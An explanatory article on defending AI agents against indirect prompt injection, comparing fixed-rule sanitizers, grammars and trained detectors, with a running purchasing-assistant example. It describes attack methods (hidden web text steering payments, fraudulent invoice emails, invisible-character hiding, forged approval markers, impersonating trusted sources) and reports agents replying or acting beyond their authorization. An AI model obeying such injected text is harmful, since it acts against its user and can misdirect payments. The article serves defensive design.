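# Fixed rules or trained detectors: filtering untrusted content before an AI agent reads it

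## How untrusted content reaches an agent, and the two kinds of filter

An AI agent is a program that connects a large language model to tools such as email search, a web browser or a payment service. A large language model is a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. The Frontier Model Forum says in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the term "AI agent" has no settled definition, but uses it to mean a system that performs goal-directed tasks for a user with external tools.

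Untrusted content is text or data that an agent will read and that someone other than the user or the developer can write, such as a supplier's email, a shopper's review or a web page. It gives outsiders a way to influence what the agent does. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in such content to make the agent act against the user's intention. Developers can filter the content before the language model reads it, using fixed rules that strip, rewrite or refuse parts of it, a second model trained to recognize attacks, or both.

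### The agent loop

A company might give its buyers an AI purchasing assistant that reads supplier emails, opens product pages on the web, looks up orders in the company's database and can schedule payments. A buyer could ask it to pay the latest invoice from a supplier, Norland Paper, if the amount matches the order.

The language model cannot run a search or move money. It can only produce text, and the program around it does the rest. The cycle, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* lays it out for developers who build on the company's Claude models, goes roughly like this:

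1. The program sends the model the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the buyer's request.
2. The model returns a structured request for a tool, here a search for emails from Norland Paper.
3. The program runs the search and gets back some emails. These are the tool output.
4. The program appends the tool output to everything that came before and sends the whole of it to the model again.
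5. The model returns either another tool request, in which case the program goes back to step 3, or a final answer.

The agent context is everything the model receives at one step, including instructions, history and tool outputs. For the Norland invoice, the loop might run three times, once each for the email, the order record and the payment. The context grows with each turn unless the developer trims it, so an email that the program fetched on the first turn is still there when the model produces the payment request on the third. Text that the assistant read for one purpose can therefore affect an action it takes for another.

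A filter works between steps 3 and 4. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a set-up in which a small trained model screens each tool output before it enters the context. If the model flags an output, the program either drops it or stops the task and asks a person.

### What a stranger can write

Whether part of an agent's context needs filtering depends on who can write to it, which for the purchasing assistant varies by field.

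| What the assistant reads | Who writes it | Can a stranger write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions, tool descriptions | The developer | No |
| The buyer's request | The user | No |
| Email: sender address, message number | The mail service | No |
| Email: subject, body, attachments | Whoever sends the email | Yes |
| Product page: description, reviews | The seller and its customers | Yes |
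| Order record: number, date, amount | The company's own system | No |
| Order record: product name | The seller, through its catalog | Yes |
| Payment confirmation | The payment service | No |

The split within the email follows Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. They count the sender field as trusted because they assume that the mail service works correctly, which is not always a safe assumption.

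The product name is the easiest row to overlook. A marketplace seller chooses a product's catalog name, and an order keeps the name as it stood at the time of purchase. The order database therefore contains third-party text, though a developer might well exempt it from filtering because it belongs to the company. Liu used this field to test filters on a simulated retailer because a third party plausibly controls its text inside an otherwise internal record.

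Attackers already put injected text in these places. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described phishing emails, found by the security company Barracuda, that target AI assistants as well as people. Later that month, the email security company Sublime Security described an invoice fraud campaign with injected text aimed at email agents, which closely resembles the purchasing assistant example. All three findings come from companies that sell defenses, so they are better evidence that attempts exist than of how common they are.

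### Why position does not tell the model what is an instruction

The agent can have trouble here even though the program can distinguish the buyer's text from text in an email, because the program put each in its place.

The program running the agent tracks where each piece of text came from, but the model receives everything as one long sequence of tokens (short pieces of text). Special markers in that sequence label which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, and the model follows these labels only to the extent that it learned to in training. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. When using SQL, the language programs use to query databases, a careful programmer sends the command and the customer's input separately, so the database engine cannot run the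 input as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no such division between data and instructions, because all it does is predict the next token.

In tests on four models, the style of a text had more influence than its label on which source the model attributed it to. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) trained simple classifiers to detect this attribution from the models' internal states, then relabeled ordinary user messages from real conversations as tool output. The classifiers still assigned an average probability of 76% to 88% to the user, depending on the model, and never more than 20% to tools.

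A text's position in the input is no more reliable as a cue. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to follow the developer's text and treat the user's text only as data. The model did well at first, but when they put a few harmless general sentences before the developer's instruction, its performance on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. It had partly learned to treat whatever text came nearest the beginning as the instruction. Extra training examples reduced the problem, though the researchers expected other shortcuts to appear.

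These experiments used models of at most 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Training lowers the odds of a successful injection. Anthropic trains Claude to be skeptical of instructions that arrive in tool outputs, according to its *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*. In Ye and colleagues' agent tests, standard injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. However, attacks that imitated a more trusted source succeeded more than half the time against every model, so developers can't rely on training alone to block injections.

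The developer also can't just tell the model to disregard tool outputs. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test suite for agents in which one task is to pay a bill stored in a text file. The agent cannot do this without taking the payment details from the file. The purchasing assistant likewise needs the details in every invoice it handles.

### Instruction injection and data injection

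Untrusted content can mislead an agent even when nothing in it looks like a command. Choi and colleagues therefore classify indirect prompt injections by what the model mistakes the attacker's text for.

In an instruction injection, the model treats untrusted content as an instruction. For example, a product page might include a line asking any AI assistant that reads it to end its summary with a haiku. If the assistant follows that line, a buyer who asked only for the price of printer paper also gets a haiku.

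In a data injection, the model mistakes untrusted content for trusted data. Suppose a newsletter from an unknown address ends with the signature of Norland Paper's accounts department. A buyer asks an AI assistant which suppliers wrote this week, and the assistant includes Norland. The newsletter contained no instructions. The assistant carried out the buyer's request, but it took the sender's name from the body, which a stranger wrote, instead of the field that the mail service fills in.

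Let *I* be the instructions in the agent context, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the text that the attacker adds to *U*. In both instruction injection and data injection, the model receives (*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*). An instruction injection succeeds if the output is nearly what the model would have produced from (*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*), where the attacker's text is among the instructions. A data injection succeeds if the output is nearly what the model would have produced from (*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*), where the attacker's text is among the trusted data.

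The difference between instruction injection and data injection hardly matters when only a haiku is at stake. Once the assistant can schedule payments, either form could send money to the wrong account, and a filter that looks for commands would miss the newsletter because it contains none. Choi and colleagues found that most existing defenses against instruction injection don't reliably stop data injection.

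### Fixed code and trained models

Deterministic preprocessing runs content through fixed code that gives the same result for the same input. For the purchasing assistant, it might include a sanitizer, which removes or rewrites the dangerous parts of an input and passes on the rest, such as a routine that deletes hidden text from product pages. It might also include an allowlist, which admits only what is listed, such as emails from registered supplier addresses, and refuses everything else. Anthropic also advises developers to encode untrusted text as JSON, a standard notation for structured data. The encoding encloses the body of an email in quotation marks and specially marks any that appear within it, so that a program reading the result cannot mistake where the body ends. However, the language model reads the same characters as text, and nothing forces it to treat the quotation marks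 as a boundary.

A learned filter is a trained model that flags or rewrites content before the agent reads it. Most are detectors, which score each piece of content and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Examples include Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which comes in two small sizes. A developer can also use a small general-purpose language model as a filter. Anthropic suggests asking Claude Haiku 4.5 whether a tool output contains instructions that try to redirect the assistant, and withholding the output if the answer is yes.

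A detector can learn to recognize phrasings that no programmer thought to list, but it can judge only from what it receives. An email announcing that Norland Paper has changed its bank may use the same words whether it is routine or fraudulent. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that recognizing a well-developed attack is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context.

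Security engineers often classify defenses as probabilistic or deterministic, a distinction related to the one between trained detectors and fixed rules. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025), Microsoft defines a probabilistic defense as one that can make an attack less likely but, because of randomness in the system, may not prevent or detect every instance. A deterministic defense can guarantee, through certain design choices, that a particular attack will not succeed, even if the system around it contains probabilistic parts such as a language model. Microsoft prefers deterministic defenses where they are available, and calls deterministic detection of indirect prompt injection an open research challenge.

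A rule can run the same way every time and still guarantee very little protection. A denylist, for example, refuses whatever is on it and admits everything else. If it lists certain suspicious phrases, it will always refuse emails that contain them, but an attacker can reword the message. David C warns against the approach for this reason. A detector with fixed parameters will also usually give the same email the same score twice, but it counts as probabilistic because nobody can say beforehand which attacks it will miss. A filter can guarantee protection only if it is complete, meaning that it stops every member of a stated class of attack.

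### Counting errors

Suppose the company tests a detector on its purchasing assistant. The company runs 200 ordinary tasks, which produce 1,000 harmless tool outputs, and 50 attack attempts, each with injected text in one tool output. The detector's scores run from 0 to 1, and the company tries two thresholds. The counts are invented.

| | No detector | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
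| Harmless outputs flagged, of 1,000 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Injected outputs flagged, of 50 | 0 | 40 | 25 |
| Attacks that achieve their goal, of 50 | 15 | 3 | 8 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, of 200 | 170 | 150 | 162 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags, which is 3% at the lower threshold and 1% at the higher. The detection rate is the share of injected inputs that it flags, which is 80% at the lower threshold and 50% at the higher. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a detection rate means little without the matching false positive rate. Liu compares detectors by their detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, reasoning that an agent at work reads far more harmless outputs than injected ones.

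Those two rates describe the filter itself, while the other two rows describe the agent with the filter in place. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It falls from 30% without a detector to 6% at the lower threshold. That is less than the 20% of injected outputs the detector misses, because the agent does not act on everything that gets through. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, and it drops from 85% to 75%. A false positive rate of 3% can lower utility that much because each task involves several tool outputs and a single flag may be enough to stop the task. Debenedetti and colleagues also report utility under attack, the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.

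Researchers take such counts mostly from public benchmarks, and three come up repeatedly. AgentDojo, from Debenedetti and colleagues, combines 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases, and uses fixed code to check whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) introduced BIPIA, which plants instructions in outside material such as emails, tables and answers to coding questions, and measures how often a model follows them. *τ-bench*, from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), has an agent serve a simulated customer under a company's rules and compares the final database with the correct one. It contains no attacks, so Liu had to add them.

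## Deciding what a filter can be asked to guarantee

Calling a filter complete is meaningful only if the claim specifies a class of attack that the filter always stops. A vendor's promise to "stop prompt injection" doesn't specify one. A filter that discards every email is complete against anything an email could carry, but it is useless, so a developer has to specify what the filter must let through as well as what it must block.

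The company with the purchasing assistant could promise that filtered supplier emails contain no characters from a fixed list of invisible characters. This is a property of form, which a program can check by inspecting the text alone. The company could instead promise that no sentence in the emails will steer the assistant, but that concerns meaning and depends on more than the text.

### What the text settles and what it doesn't

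The filter has a list of banned characters, *S*. It goes through the email one character at a time, copying each character that is not in *S* and skipping each one that is. The result contains only copied characters, so none of them is in *S*. This argument covers more than any amount of testing could, because it applies to every possible email, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The argument applies only to the text as it leaves the filter. If another program decodes or converts the text afterwards, banned characters may come back, so the filter has to run last. The filter also stops only a small class of attacks, because an instruction in ordinary letters passes through unchanged. Microsoft notes that attackers can hide instructions in non-printing characters, but also that a plain text file is enough to carry an injection.

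Whether a sentence steers the assistant depends partly on which model reads it. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) refined a set of emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6 until it sent replies that its user had not authorized. The same emails worked 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro. If the company replaces the model behind its assistant, the set of dangerous emails changes, even though the filter and the emails stay the same.

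Whether an assistant should act on an email also depends on what the user asked for. In another experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. The clause either claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply or said only that an automated reply would be fine. An assistant received each email under two kinds of request, one for only a summary and one for replies. For both versions, replying was right only when the user had asked for replies. A filter that receives only the email therefore cannot determine whether the assistant should reply.

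The assistant, running Llama 3.3 70B, also did poorly. It replied in over 97% of cases when it was authorized to, but also in about half of the cases when it wasn't. Meta's Prompt Guard detectors, given only the emails, distinguished the two versions at about chance level. Training on such pairs might improve their accuracy, but the detectors would still have no access to what the user had asked for.

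Earlier messages in the context can change whether an agent carries out a request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents a limited job and then a request outside the limits of that job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 30% of these requests when they came right after the user's instructions, but only 7% when the context also contained some earlier, legitimate requests. The rate for GPT-5.4 fell less, from 36% to 25%.

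*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that common benchmarks such as AgentDojo treat every injected instruction as an attack, even if the same action would have been authorized from a legitimate source. This makes scoring simple, but a filter can do well without tracking what the user wants.

### Accepting only what a grammar describes

The most developed theory of guarantees about form is language-theoretic security, or LangSec. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (technical report 2011, journal article 2013), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argue that many security failures start with how programs check their inputs. Programmers tend to scatter small checks through the code, and together these rarely guarantee what the rest of the program assumes about the data. LangSec's alternative is to define exactly which inputs the program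 needs in a formal grammar, build a parser from that grammar, and reject any input that doesn't match before other code uses it.

For the invoices that the purchasing assistant handles, a grammar could be as small as this:

- An invoice consists of a number, an amount and a due date.
- A number is "INV-" followed by six digits.
- An amount is one to six digits, a point and two more digits.
- A due date is four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits.

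The parser rejects an invoice that breaks these rules instead of trying to repair it, and somebody at Norland Paper has to send it again. In return, the company knows the form of every invoice that gets through. Sassaman and colleagues call a parser "sound" if it accepts only inputs that fit its grammar, and "complete" if it accepts every valid input. Completeness in this sense is different from the completeness of a filter.

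How far this works depends on how complicated the format is. A program with a small, fixed amount of memory can check the invoice number. Checking nested brackets takes a stack, a kind of memory that grows with the depth of the nesting. Formats in which one part states the length of another are harder still. If a format can express arbitrary computation, no program can decide for every input whether it is valid. Sassaman and colleagues put PDF and modern HTML with its styling language in this last group, so the limit applies to an assistant that reads PDF invoices and product pages. They advise choosing the simplest format that will do the job. Norland, for example, could collect invoice details through a form with three fields instead of a PDF attachment.

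Every program that uses a grammar also has to interpret it the same way. A parser differential occurs when two programs read different structures from the same input. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, starts with a model in which two parsers accept the same valid input but build different trees from it. In the survey's 18 cases, the input is often invalid, but both parsers accept it anyway and interpret it differently. The causes range from programming mistakes to vague specifications. In one case, the authority that issued website certificates and the browsers that checked them read different names from the same certificate, so an attacker could pass off a site as a bank's. In another, one part of Android verified some contents of an app package, and another part extracted different contents from it.

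This matters for any filter that parses a web page before another program parses it again, and HTML sanitizers have failed in this way. A developer can't generally prove that two parsers agree, because the problem is undecidable for all but fairly simple grammars. It is safer to parse the content once and pass on the extracted fields instead of the original page. Sassaman and colleagues describe a tool called Dejector that avoids the problem for database queries by using the database's own grammar, but it works with only one revision of the database's parser.

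They are pessimistic about placing a monitor in front of a vulnerable program, because the monitor has to interpret input the same way the program does. If the program is a language model, the monitor would have to predict how the model will interpret each sentence, which no grammar can do. LangSec can still help where both sides can agree on a format, and *CBCL* (2026) applies it to messages between AI agents. But checking the grammar of "Please pay by Friday" can't establish whether Norland or a thief sent it, because the sentence is correct English either way.

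### Why a prompt has no parameterized query

Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers largely solved it with a guarantee about form. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text in a field such as a search box, and the program pastes it into a database command, where it changes what the command does. Careful programmers send the command and the text separately, in what is called a parameterized query. To look up what the company owes a supplier, a program might send this:

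`SELECT amount FROM orders WHERE supplier = ?`

The database parses the command and builds a tree of its parts, with an empty slot where the question mark stands. It then puts the supplier's name into the slot as a value. It never parses the name as SQL, so no name can add a branch to the tree, and the programmer does not need a list of suspicious names.

Prompts have no such slot, as David C argued in the December 2025 article for the National Cyber Security Centre. Labels, training and detectors can only approximate one. A database can store a name without interpreting it, but a language model has to interpret an email to summarize it.

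David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary one, but David C doubts that anyone can fully fix a language model. He advises developers to put more effort into fixed limits on what the system can do than into keeping malicious text away from it. He cites SQL injection as a precedent. It dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites, few of which had defenses.

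This argument is based on how the models work, and David C concludes only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have as complete a fix. We can't infer from the lack of a built-in boundary how rare training could make failures.

Parameterized SQL queries also offer slightly less protection than the comparison implies. They keep a value from changing the structure of the command, but they don't check whether the value is true, so a query would store a thief's bank account number just as safely as Norland's. Likewise, even a model that perfectly separated data from instructions would resist only instruction injection, not data injection.

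### Undecidable policies

Several researchers have tried to prove that certain filters are impossible. Their results rest on quite different assumptions, and none rules out every useful filter.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that keep a model's users from obtaining harmful content. In the purchasing assistant's case the attacker is a stranger and the user is the victim, but part of the argument concerns any text going into or out of a model. It has three premises:

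1. Some of the texts that the filter judges describe programs.
2. Whether such a text is acceptable depends on what the program does, whatever the text looks like.
3. Some programs are acceptable and others are not.

Given these premises, Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a filter that is right about every program. Suppose such a filter existed, and a program that runs forever and does nothing else counts as acceptable. For any program *A*, one could write a new program that runs *A* to the end and then does something forbidden. The new program misbehaves only if *A* finishes. The filter's verdict would therefore reveal whether *A* ever finishes, which no method can determine for every program.

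Rice's theorem is about ideal computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones, though they point to malware detection as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too. A bigger limitation for the purchasing assistant is that most supplier emails contain nothing like a program, and the theorem doesn't show that detecting ordinary persuasion in English is undecidable.

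Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, for texts of limited length, a filter on meaning must permit either everything or nothing under three assumptions: the model can rewrite its output in any way the user asks, a harmful text is still harmful after a rewriting the user can reverse, and the filter has no information about which rewritings the user can reverse. The result covers only outputs, and they say it does not establish the same for inputs, which the purchasing assistant's filter handles.

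A later paper, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), makes the limit more precise. An exact guard on a model's outputs exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning a program can always determine whether a text complies. If the policy is undecidable, a guard can still block every forbidden output, but it will also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A developer can also choose a decidable policy. Glukhov and colleagues suggest replacing free text with a fixed set of templates, such as "[sender] expects payment of invoice [number] by [date]". The developer can check every template in advance, and the program can pass the names and numbers directly to other tools without showing them to the model. Any part of the email that doesn't fit a template is lost.

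### A filter weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on input filters using cryptography. They show that there is a language model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter of a certain kind can tell those prompts from innocent ones. The result depends on five conditions:

1. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working together.
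2. The filter runs much faster than the model.
3. The filter has no access to the inside of the model, though its developers can try out prompts on the model during training.
4. Innocent prompts vary a great deal.
5. The model is one that the researchers designed for the proof.

Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist. The proof uses a version from 1996 that relies on a kind of arithmetic quantum computers could break. Newer versions, including several from 2025, rely on a problem called Learning With Errors, which may resist quantum attacks. Ball and colleagues discuss adapting the proof to time-lock puzzles in general, so breaking the 1996 version would not necessarily invalidate the argument.

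The fifth condition does more to limit what the theorem means in practice. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the result. However, their conclusion that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety goes further than the proof. The proof rules out a method that would produce a working filter for *every* model, and it doesn't show that a filter for the purchasing assistant's model must fail.

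The result extends to much slower filters, which also fail if the model cooperates with the attacker. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them have limits too, assuming a suitable method for watermarking text exists.

Each condition also suggests a way around the theorem. A company could use a filter as powerful as the model, but this would roughly double its computing bill, and it would have to explain why it trusts the filter more than the model. It could use a filter that examines the model's internal states, as Microsoft's experimental TaskTracker does. Or it could restrict the input, because the theorem applies only if innocent prompts vary widely, and a field that accepts only a due date allows very little variation.

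### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument doesn't depend on any assumption about computing power. It starts from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can supply a false value for any of these factors, such as a claim that a manager has already approved a request, and the action would be appropriate if the claim were true.

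The email announcing that Norland Paper has changed its bank could be genuine, or a thief could have written the same email. Suppose everything the assistant can observe is identical in both cases, including its history with Norland and the result of any checks. The assistant must then accept the new account with the same probability *p* in both. It pays the thief with probability *p* and refuses the genuine change with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A more capable model would do no better, because it would have no evidence to tell the two cases apart.

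The best policy then depends on costs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 50 of these emails is fraudulent, that paying a thief costs $10,000 and that refusing a genuine change costs $100. Accepting every change costs $200 per email on average, and refusing every change costs $98. Deciding at random falls in between. If a phone call to the number on file costs $10 and reliably shows whether the change is genuine, calling every time is cheaper than any of these policies.

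The call helps because its result differs between the two situations, so the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this and do not prove that indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which seems plausible but is a forecast. A filter that receives only the email already has this problem, because the email is the same in both situations.

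Researchers can still prove things about the agent as a whole. The strictest guarantee, noninterference, requires that untrusted content have no influence on what the agent does, so an assistant that met it could not read an invoice and pay the amount listed. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) compares the agent with an imaginary copy that has the same plan and safeguards but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The agent passes if it has no leaks that the copy lacks. Dongol proved or refuted this property for several agent designs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The guarantee comes from the agent's design and does not require a filter that recognizes attacks.

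### Three guarantees for the purchasing assistant

The company could write these three guarantees into its specification. Code can meet the first two.

1. *No character from list* S *remains in any supplier text that enters the agent context.* The code has to run after every other conversion, and on every route by which supplier text can arrive, including product names in the order database.
2. *Only a number, an amount and a due date enter the agent context from an invoice, and each matches the invoice grammar.* One parser has to do the work and pass on the three fields without the original document. The amount could still be wrong, so the company also needs to compare it with the order.
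3. *No supplier email that passes the filter will make the assistant act against the buyer's intention.* No known filter can guarantee this while still letting ordinary supplier emails through. The company can only estimate how often a filter fails, using the attacks it has thought to test.

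## Cleaning text and HTML by fixed rules

An email from Norland Paper reaches the purchasing assistant's program as bytes. The program may have to undo a transport encoding, parse the HTML inside and open a PDF attachment before it has any text to give the model. Fixed rules can clean the content at each step, but a later step can bring back something an earlier rule removed, so the order of the steps matters.

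### Decoding once

Mail programs often encode the body of an email so that it survives transport, and web pages represent some characters with codes, such as `&lt;` for the less-than sign. The safest rule is to decode each declared layer of encoding exactly once, before any check, and to pass the decoded result to every later step. This guarantees only that all checks examine the same characters.

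Decoding twice damages text about code. An HTML tutorial contains `&lt;b&gt;` so that readers see the tag `<b>`. If a filter decodes the tutorial and another program then parses the result as HTML, the tag vanishes and the words after it turn bold. An attacker can exploit the same mistake to turn harmless text into working code.

The decoder also has to be strict. UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes, has one correct byte sequence for each character, but a lax decoder also accepts longer ones, which a check for the correct sequence will miss. According to unicodebook's *Unicode issues*, a decoder has to reject these overlong sequences. A strict decoder will also reject some legitimate mail from old systems that mislabel their encoding, and someone will have to ask the sender for it again.

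None of this covers an encoding that the message doesn't declare. The decoder treats a block of encoded text in the body of an email as ordinary letters and digits, though a capable model may be able to read it.

### Two normal forms

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows more than one way to write the same thing. The "é" in "café" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Normalization converts these to one version. Of the four standard forms, NFC and NFKC matter most for a filter. NFC merges only versions that should always look and behave the same. NFKC also merges related characters that may look different, such as a superscript 2 and an ordinary 2.

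| Text in the email | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Café, with a separate accent | Café, with a single é | Café, with a single é |
| Ａ４ paper, in the wide letters common in Japanese text | Ａ４ paper | A4 paper |
| 80 g/m² | 80 g/m² | 80 g/m2 |
| 1¼ tons | 1¼ tons | 11⁄4 tons |

The last row would be a serious error for a purchasing assistant. NFKC replaces the single character "¼" with a 1, a fraction slash and a 4, so "1¼ tons" becomes "11⁄4 tons", which reads as eleven quarters, or 2¾ tons. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because it can erase distinctions that carry meaning, for example in mathematical notation. The Consortium's FAQ, *Normalization*, recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers such as user names. Neither form changes plain unaccented English, so most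 source code is unchanged apart from any special symbols.

NFC guarantees that two strings the standard treats as equivalent end up with identical characters, so an accent stored as a separate character can't make a search for a supplier's name fail. NFKC extends this to variants such as wide letters. It does not turn a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin "a" it resembles, because they are different letters in Unicode. It also leaves the common zero-width characters in place, so removing those takes a separate rule. Developers sometimes expect NFKC to do more than it does. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, use it in an agent's input filter to counter lookalike characters, and the benchmark *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) pairs it with the removal of control characters for a similar purpose.

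Normalization has to come before any check that depends on it. In 2007, attackers got past security checks by using wide versions of the period and slash. NFKC normalization converts these to the ordinary characters, so a check that runs before the conversion misses them.

A company can keep both forms. It could compare an NFKC copy of a supplier's name with its records and give the model the NFC text, which preserves the fraction. This works for lookups but would not work for a rule meant to guarantee something about the text the model receives, because the rule would be checking the NFKC copy.

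### Invisible and control characters

Some Unicode characters are invisible. They join letters, set the direction of writing or select a variant of a symbol, but an attacker can also use them to write a message that no person will notice. A filter that runs last and deletes every character on a fixed list prevents those characters from reaching the agent.

How much danger this removes is less clear. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) asked five models trivia questions that contained a different answer in invisible characters. Without tools or hints, the models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run code, the rate was between 0 and 11%. For some models, it came close to 100% when the prompt also told them that the characters contained a hidden instruction. Graves treats the results with hints as a measure of what the models can decode, and those without hints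 as a measure of how readily they do it unprompted. All five models are now fairly old, and newer ones may be better at both decoding and ignoring such text.

Deleting the characters takes little computation, but it damages some legitimate text. The emoji for a woman working in technology is made of a woman, a zero-width joiner and a laptop, and without the joiner it displays as a separate woman and laptop. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain invisible tag characters and turn into plain black flags without them. Several Indic scripts use joiners to control how letters combine, and Persian uses a related character inside ordinary words. If the list includes tabs and line breaks, which are technically control characters, the filter will also ruin source code, for example in Python, where indentation marks the structure of a program.

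A company whose suppliers all write in English can accept broken emoji and make exceptions only for tabs and line breaks, but a company with suppliers in India can't, because some Indian scripts need joiners. Graves suggests targeting the specific patterns that known hiding schemes use. This spares more legitimate text, but it is a denylist, so it covers only schemes already described. Another option is to allow a joiner only between two emoji or between two letters of a script that needs it. This rule blocks less than a ban, but a program can still check it completely.

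Deleting characters can undo normalization. If an invisible character stands between an "e" and its accent, deleting it puts the two next to each other, and NFC then requires a single "é". More generally, the Unicode Consortium notes that joining two normalized strings doesn't always produce a normalized string. The program therefore needs to normalize again after deleting anything.

### Comments and hidden elements

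Browsers don't display HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source. A program that gives a model the raw source includes these comments, so an agent can read text that a person viewing the page doesn't see.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, measured how common hidden text is on GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. They examined about 142.7 million issues, proposed changes and comments. After they excluded markers left by well-known tools, 3.4% of the items contained hidden text. Most of it was harmless, such as notes to human editors or disabled passages. They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text aimed at AI agents, and 43 of these were attacks.

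About two thirds of the 2,281 cases came from projects that coordinate their own agents through hidden markers. Stripping all comments would break this coordination, but it is probably still worth doing, because anyone who can post a comment can forge a marker, and 10 projects used markers to record approvals or skipped checks. A project could keep the same records in a place where strangers can't write.

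Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no attack succeeded once the HTML comments were stripped. This is weaker evidence for stripping than it seems, because their detector searched issues and comments only for text inside HTML comments, so every attack in the sample was in text that stripping removes.

HTML's grammar defines comments, so a program with a correct parser can remove all of them. A simple text search is riskier because it could delete part of a code example, where GitHub displays comments as ordinary text.

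Hidden elements are harder to define. A page can hide a paragraph with a style rule, a tiny font, a text color that matches the background or a script that runs after loading. A program has to render the page to find out whether a person would see the paragraph, and the result may depend on the browser and the window size. It can also depend on the website. GitHub strips style rules from a project's README, while some package registries and documentation sites apply them, so a sentence hidden on those sites can be visible on GitHub. In practice, a rule that removes hidden elements is a denylist of known ways to hide them.

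It also removes information that buyers need. A shop may put a product's dimensions in a panel that stays closed until someone clicks it, or add hidden descriptions for blind customers.

Still, discarding what browsers don't display would stop many of the injections now on the web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added pages from two other search services and confirmed about 15,400 injections. About 70% were in parts of a page or server response that browsers don't display, such as headers, comments and metadata. They searched for known phrases, so the share may differ for attacks with less familiar wording.

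### Reducing HTML and PDF to text

The last conversion keeps only the text between tags, so no script, comment, link address or hidden attribute reaches the model.

Converting HTML to plain text can remove information the agent needs. When a shop crosses out $40 and writes $32 beside it, the plain text contains both prices but doesn't show which is current. A price list may lose its columns, making it unclear which number belongs to which product. Links also disappear, so an agent that needs to open the order page can't find it.

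An injection that gets through can also be more effective in plain text. In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize pages containing injections, using four page formats. Smaller models followed the injected text up to 8% of the time when the page was plain text, but 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the format preserved the page's structure. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to structural cues. A sentence inside a comment looks out of place, but it looks like part of the page once the comment marks are gone. The program should therefore remove comments and hidden elements before converting the page to plain text.

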